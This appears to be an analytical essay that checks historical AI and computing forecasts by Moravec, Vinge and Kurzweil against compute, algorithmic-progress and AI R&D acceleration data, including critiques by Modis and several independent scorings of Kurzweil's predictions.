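Cheap chips did help start the present era of AI. It began in 2012, when three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network with 650,000 neurons that recognised photographs far better than any rival. They used two video-game graphics cards, which cost about $500 each, and backpropagation, the method Bostrom had doubted. Backpropagation had been well known since the 1980s but needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then, which supports Moravec against McCarthy, at least for that breakthrough.

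After 2012, spending grew much faster than chips improved. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing every year, companies must have made up the remaining factor of about three with bigger budgets and longer training.

The amounts far exceed what Moravec had in mind. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take a single machine of his human-equivalent power about 30,000 years. A brain working at his rate would perform only about a thousandth as many operations in 30 years. The $1,000 computer was therefore the wrong milestone for building an intelligent machine, though it is a better guide to the cost of running one. Moravec had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. Companies now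 spend far more than that on one training run because they can sell millions of copies of the result. Moravec knew that machines could copy what they learned, but he did not consider how much more a company would therefore pay to train one.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4 in 2022. So most of those Claude models took less than five times as much computing to train as GPT-4, though they are far more capable. Outside Anthropic, "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by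 a factor of about six each year.

On those figures, software has been improving faster than hardware, the opposite of what Lanier expected. But the two are hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Data from OpenAI show how misleading a single trend can be. In November the company published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text before any further training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, almost entirely because of what the company did after pretraining. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in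 which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The trend broke in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since then than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Still, someone who extended the earlier trend in 2025 would have expected very slow progress, and would have been wrong about both the loss and the models' abilities.

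The hardware forecasters were right about computing power, which was one necessary condition. Neural networks needed roughly as much as Moravec and Bostrom had said, and chips supplied it on schedule. Bostrom was wrong to expect progress to come through neuroscience, since AI researchers built these systems without first working out how the brain learns. None of the forecasters' curves included spending or algorithms. Vinge's 25-year range was wide enough to allow for these mistakes, but Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s, which used the same reasoning with a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, were decades too early.

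### The end of the human era

Vinge also thought that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and that the post-human era would begin within "a month or two (or a day or two)" of it. AI has overtaken people in one field after another, including checkers and chess in the 1990s, and people still run companies and governments. This counts against a sudden break. But AI does not yet surpass people in general ability, so nobody knows what will happen when it does.

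The feedback loop that Good and Vinge described has begun in a mild form. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and that they tentatively attribute about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI.

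The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. It also applies mainly to tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Working twice as fast is far short of an explosion, and one measured doubling cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating as ideas get harder to find. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

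Most forecasters outside the companies expect a slower transition. For "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

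The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs. The milestone is demanding, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. If the panel is right, Vinge's 2030 is nearly two decades too early for intelligence that surpasses people in every field, and Moravec's guess of about 2050 is close for mental work.

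## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects machines to match people at everything by 2029, a year before Vinge's deadline. He built a reading machine for blind people and early commercial speech recognition systems, and he says he started collecting data on technology because most inventions fail through bad timing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. His forecasts are unusually easy to check because he made well over a hundred for 2009 alone.

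Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the general argument behind the dates:

1. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so progress speeds up. Engineers, for example, design computers on computers.
2. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. Any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new one then takes over and overall growth continues.

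The third step is the envelope curve that Stine had used for speed. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law applied to "all of technology" and to biological evolution. By *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he had restricted it to information technologies, and he complained of critics who asked why razors did not yet have eight blades. The narrower law excludes aeroplanes and reactors, but Kurzweil still needs it to cover medicine. He argues that it does because biologists can now read genes and simulate treatments on computers.

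### The computing curve since 1890

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculating machines. The chart starts with the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census and continues through machines built from relays, valves, transistors and chips. Moore's law describes only the last of these five technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

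On a logarithmic scale the points curve upward. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained the bend with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the money spent on computing:

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

where a and b are constants. Together these give dV/dt = abNV. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate abN, and V follows a double exponential.

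The model leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find. It implies that doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. But Bloom and his colleagues found that for chips, a steep rise in research effort only kept the growth rate from falling.

Kurzweil also published the formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

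| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate, and concluded that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. According to the blog post *Halfway to the Singularity*, $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of that in 2023, even by Kurzweil's own data.

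The formula held until 2009, when it predicted about 600 billion calculations a second for $1,000, and a computer at that price with a good graphics card could do that many. By 2023, a $1,000 computer was a hundredfold short of the prediction, so computing per dollar must have doubled only about every two years in between. The growth rate had fallen back to its 1950s level, although the law predicted that it would keep rising. The yearly doubling of the 1990s had depended partly on clock speeds, which stopped rising three years after Kurzweil's essay.

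The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation. Kurzweil allowed for the simpler arithmetic of neural networks, which he thought was at least a hundred times cheaper. The $2,000 graphics card of 2025 has an advertised top speed of about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in four-bit arithmetic, the least precise it offers. That is still about 30 times less per dollar than the formula gives for 2025.

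Many critics told Kurzweil that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat. He replied that a calculation needs almost no material, and that the ultimate limits of matter and energy would not constrain growth until after this century. By 2010 he expected to reach them late in this century. He was right that these limits were far off, but heat, leakage and cost reduced the growth rate anyway.

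### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", meaning the rate of 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This overstates the result, because the rate reaches its closing value only on the last day of each decade. Counted continuously, the sum is

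(10/ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

The same shortcut explains another of his figures, that a century of progress would take only 25 years. Continuous counting gives 30 years. These differences are small for a claim this bold, and the ratio between the two centuries is 1,024 either way.

The larger problem is that a "year of progress" has no clear definition. Kurzweil says he is measuring the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, but he gives no rule for counting them. In a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, he put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. By his method of counting, the period from 2001 to 2026 has already brought 108 such years, more than five times as much progress as the entire twentieth century.

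Kurzweil's claim of accelerating progress is clearly true only of computing, and his argument depends on it being true of technology in general. Computers have done far more calculations since 2000 than in all the years before. But world life expectancy rose by about 34 years in the twentieth century and has risen by about seven since, and the kitchens and bathrooms that Robert Gordon described have hardly changed.

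The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that the reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. He starts from Kurzweil's statement that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the 20 years' worth after that only seven. If every instalment took half as long as the last, progress would become infinite in 2028. This is a little unfair, because if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the third instalment takes about four and a half years, not three and a half, and total progress stays finite at every date.

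### The milestone chart

Kurzweil argued that acceleration was much older than computers. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, new body plans in the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He wrote that the first steps in technology, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, and that by 2001 a paradigm shift took only a few years. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted such milestones on logarithmic axes, with how long ago each event happened on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line.

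A list of milestones can produce this line even if history isn't accelerating, because people remember recent events in finer detail. If someone lists one milestone from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250 and one from 125, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. The gaps shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, so the chart shows a straight line, with events crowding together just before the list was made. Someone in 1500 or 1900 who remembered history in the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in their own time.

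Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, reanalysed the series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He found that a simple hyperbola fits it almost perfectly and reaches infinity in about 2029. This fit doesn't necessarily support Kurzweil, because a list whose compilers remembered recent events better than distant ones would also give a hyperbola, ending close to the date it was compiled. On a scale of billions of years, the difference between 2000 and 2029 is negligible. Korotayev thinks 2029 more likely marks the point when change begins to slow.

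Kurzweil responded to the charge of bias by combining 15 lists from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar. The physicist Theodore Modis says the lists were not independent. Even if they had been, combining them could not have removed the bias, because people with the same kind of memory will make the same kind of list.

Modis was in a position to know, because he had collected the data. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explains that all of it came from two of his own articles, which used 14 lists:

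- Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates.
- The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, supplied another complete list without dates, and Modis added them.
- One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, which the others had heavily influenced.
- One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.

Kurzweil's fifteenth source was a set from Modis's second article, which was simply the average of 13 of the others.

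This undermines the chart as evidence, but it doesn't show that history failed to accelerate. Early humans made nearly the same stone axes for hundreds of thousands of years, and forgetfulness can't explain that, since archaeologists have dug up the axes. But the chart can't measure how fast history is accelerating or show whether the acceleration will continue.

Modis also attacked Kurzweil's statement that the world had reached the "knee" of the curve, where growth turns explosive. An exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's vertical scale changes.

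Modis's own alternative is less convincing because it uses the knee of a curve to estimate its ceiling. He had just shown that the knee depends on the observer's judgement, so it cannot locate a ceiling. Modis estimated where the knee would have appeared in world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and found that each had less than a thirtyfold increase left before its ceiling. He then allowed a hundredfold increase for Kurzweil's trends and concluded that computing power could not grow much after 2045.

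Modis's later forecasts set ceilings that were too low, the usual fault of fitted S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans and, for the next decade, at 33% of people outside the United States and Europe. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world's population was online. He also expected Moore's law to bring less than another eightfold increase in transistors per chip. Each of the two pieces of Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 50 times as many transistors as his latest example, a 2012 Intel processor.

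Unlike most critics, Modis has tested his view of the milestones against Kurzweil's. After the internet, which he dated to 1995, an exponential trend implied further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his S-curve implied that the next would come in about 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his original study, he reported that none of the exponential trend's three milestones had appeared.

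*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) later counted AI as a milestone equal to the internet and dated it to 2023. That is 15 years later than the exponential trend implied and ten years earlier than Modis's own S-curve forecast, so the S-curve was somewhat closer. He still expects a slowdown, with the next milestone around 2050. But in the table in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the last three gaps between milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, so the milestones are still getting closer together and the slowdown is only a forecast. He calls the method a heuristic, and 25 of the 128 events in his data came from ChatGPT.

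### Six scores for one forecaster

Opinions of Kurzweil's record range from nearly perfect to hopeless.

| Who scored | What they scored | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 forecasts for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 statements about 2009 | 30% |
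| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | A list of forecasts on Wikipedia | 7% |

The first four rows concern the same book. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split its forecasts for 2009 into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them from true to false. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Dan Luu, a programmer, reviewed the records of well-known futurists. He chose the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, the founder of the longevity prize, had linked to it when repeating Kurzweil's figure of 86%.

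Kurzweil's score depends on how the scorer divides up his forecasts. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil 50% for a passage whose only bold claim was wrong. Connected forecasts can also lower a score if one mistaken assumption causes several to fail. The score Kurzweil gave himself fell by eight percentage points within a year when he counted 147 forecasts instead of 108.

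Partial credit accounts for only eight points of the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. Those points were for forecasts he called "essentially correct", meaning that they came true within a few years of the predicted date. If only full successes count, he gives himself 78% and Armstrong's nine volunteers give him 27%.

Most of this gap comes from how people interpret the wording of the forecasts. Kurzweil had forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and some wore an iPod as a pin. He also marked correct his forecast that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips, though John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that such chips were still a niche product. Kurzweil replied that he had never said displays that project images into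 the eye would be common.

Armstrong, by contrast, told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a forecast had to be clear enough in 1999 for a reader to profit from believing it. The other rules were generous, giving Kurzweil two extra years and barring the volunteers from marking him down for stating the obvious. These rules make the 42% more credible than Kurzweil's own figure, although Youtopia's lower score shows that independent judges can also disagree.

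Luu's 7% is not directly comparable, because Luu scored a Wikipedia list of predictions from several decades. Such a list tends to favour striking predictions, while the 1999 book includes many modest ones. For example, volunteers in the 2019 assessment rated Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue as his most accurate.

The score of 42% is close to the 45% that Kahn and Wiener got for their hundred inventions, but neither score has a baseline for comparison. The drop to 24% for 2019, with half of the individual ratings plainly "false", is more informative. Kurzweil's law implies that change speeds up, so if progress is steadier, his forecasts should get worse the further ahead they are set.

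### Hardware, products and social change

The totals also hide large differences between kinds of forecast.

| Kind | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A trillion calculations a second for $1,000 by 2009 | Correct, with a graphics card |
| Hardware | A supercomputer as powerful as a brain (2 × 10¹⁶) by 2010 | 2013 |
| Hardware | The same power for $4,000 by 2019 | At least 40 times too slow |
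| Software | Computers that read and model documents by about 2020 | Roughly correct |
| Products | At least a dozen networked computers on each person by 2009 | Wrong |
| Products | Convincing virtual touch, widely available by 2019 | Wrong |
| Society | Unbroken American economic growth until 2019 | Recession in 2008–09 |
| Society | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | About 79 in the United States |

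The early hardware forecasts were good, but the later ones were too high, as one would expect from a curve that bends upward too much. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the third forecast with an Apple desktop computer and finds the computer about 1,000 times too slow. Graphics cards come closer. The forecast's $4,000 was about $6,000 after inflation, enough to buy five of the 2018 cards that each reached 10¹⁴ operations a second, but together they were still too slow by a factor of 40.

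The products Kurzweil predicted correctly were mostly extensions of things that already existed. In 1990 he foresaw portable computers with wireless links to libraries and databases around the world. That was a good forecast, but Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil did worst when he predicted that people would change how they use their senses. Of the 34 volunteers who rated the 2019 forecasts, none who rated those about virtual touch and three-dimensional phone calls called them a success.

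Kurzweil's social forecasts also depended on people's willingness to change. He expected software to do most of the teaching by 2009, with teachers focusing mainly on motivation and well-being. He expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019. That nearly happened in 2020, when a pandemic led people to adopt video technology they had owned for years but had mostly chosen not to use.

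Kurzweil's forecast about ageing rested on an overestimate of how fast life expectancy was rising. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually, a rate known as longevity escape velocity. American life expectancy was rising by about a fifth of a year annually when he wrote this. He has since moved his predicted date for reaching escape velocity to about the early 2030s.

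Kurzweil was better at predicting software than one would expect from someone known for hardware curves. In 2001 he wrote that computers would learn to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. Companies trained the first large language models on huge collections of text at the end of that decade. Reading was one of several routes to machine intelligence he described, and he thought it more promising to copy the brain using scanning robots the size of blood cells. He expected these robots to be viable by 2030, but nobody is close to building them.

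### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He has kept to that year since 1999. AI has since overtaken people in some kinds of mental work, including much of mathematics, but it remains unreliable at others and well behind at physical work. With three years left, the forecast will probably fail if "everything" includes plumbing and nursing, but it could well come true if it means most work done at a computer. Very few people in 1999 would have expected it to be this close.

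Kurzweil has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human. Under the bet's strict terms, each of three judges talks to every candidate for two hours. This is the easier of the two forecasts, because fluent conversation is among the things machines now do best.

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand human brains by 2030, or 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. At recent growth rates, it will buy less than a thousandth of that. He may be nearly right about machine intelligence even though he greatly overestimated the computing power he thought would accompany it.

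The date of 2045 depends even more on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

1. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, about as many as all human brains together.
2. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore be a billion times as powerful as all of humanity.

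Kurzweil chose a billionfold increase as the point at which human life would change beyond recognition. He had no evidence that the change would come at that point rather than after a thousandfold or trillionfold increase.

The first step now looks out of reach. If the computing power that $1,000 buys grew from 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2023 by 49% a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for AI chips, it would reach about 6 × 10¹⁷ in 2045 and would not reach 10²⁶ until the 2090s. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given result sixfold each year, they would make up the 2045 shortfall in about ten years. But that argument differs from Kurzweil's, and it extrapolates a trend with a much shorter history than his.

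Kurzweil has kept the date but now expects a smaller increase in human intelligence. He used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. According to the publisher's summary of his latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and increase their intelligence a millionfold. Brain implants have let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but these restore lost abilities, and none has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.
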